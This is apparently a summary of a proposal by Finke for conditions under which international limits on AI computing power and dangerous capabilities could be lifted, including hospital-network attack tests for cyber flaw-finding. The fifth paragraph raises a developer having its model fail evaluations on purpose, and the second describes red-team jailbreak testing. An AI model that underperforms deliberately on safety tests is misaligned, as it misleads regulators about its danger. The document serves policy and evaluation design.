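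Each condition that Finke considers has some version of this problem. If the limits end on a fixed date, developers can prepare a large training run for the day after, and lobbyists know exactly when to apply pressure. If members relax the limits after a period without serious incidents, someone who wants to keep the limits could cause an incident. The absence of incidents would also be weak evidence that the restricted systems are safe, since they would not have been in use. If members wait for experts to agree, the experts may weigh unemployment against catastrophe differently from the governments they advise.

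Technical tests are no exception. Finke describes one in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system produce harmful output. They often succeeded on individual test cases, but none of them succeeded on all ten. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A company could have met a condition based on the first result with a system that would have failed the public challenge.

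Finke grades the conditions on how accurately they track the danger, how easily members can verify them, how much freedom they leave to states and how well they have worked before. Progress in safety research and in society's defences scores high for accuracy but only medium for verifiability. A fixed date is easy to verify but a poor guide to the danger. No condition scores high on both measures, so he would give the new organisation he proposes five years to work out the conditions. If the parties can't agree by then, they may extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state that wanted the limits gone could therefore reject every condition and then refuse the extension.

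His proposal concerns a limit on computing power, and he suggests that restrictions on capabilities might not need such conditions, because they could target the danger directly. He adds that nobody yet has a definition of capability levels that developers couldn't game, and that states may disagree about which capabilities are too valuable to restrict. Even with a perfect definition of flaw-finding, members would still have to decide when to take it off the list, since the danger also depends on the computers under attack. If hospitals everywhere had repaired their software, the same model could do much less harm than when members listed the capability.

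A removal test for flaw-finding should therefore measure how well the targets withstand attack. Every year, testers could have the strongest available models attack copies of ordinary hospital networks, including some from poor countries. The committee would consider removal only after the attacks had failed for several years. A developer might instruct its model to fail on purpose, so testers would need models from several companies and the right to adjust them. They would also have to choose the networks at random, because otherwise a government could fix only the networks of the hospitals being tested.

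Under a two-step design, if controlling a capability became too expensive, members could keep it on the list but replace licences with notification. They could do this at any meeting, and the hazard finding would stand until test results justified withdrawing it. A company that wanted relief from the cost would then have less need to argue that the danger had gone.
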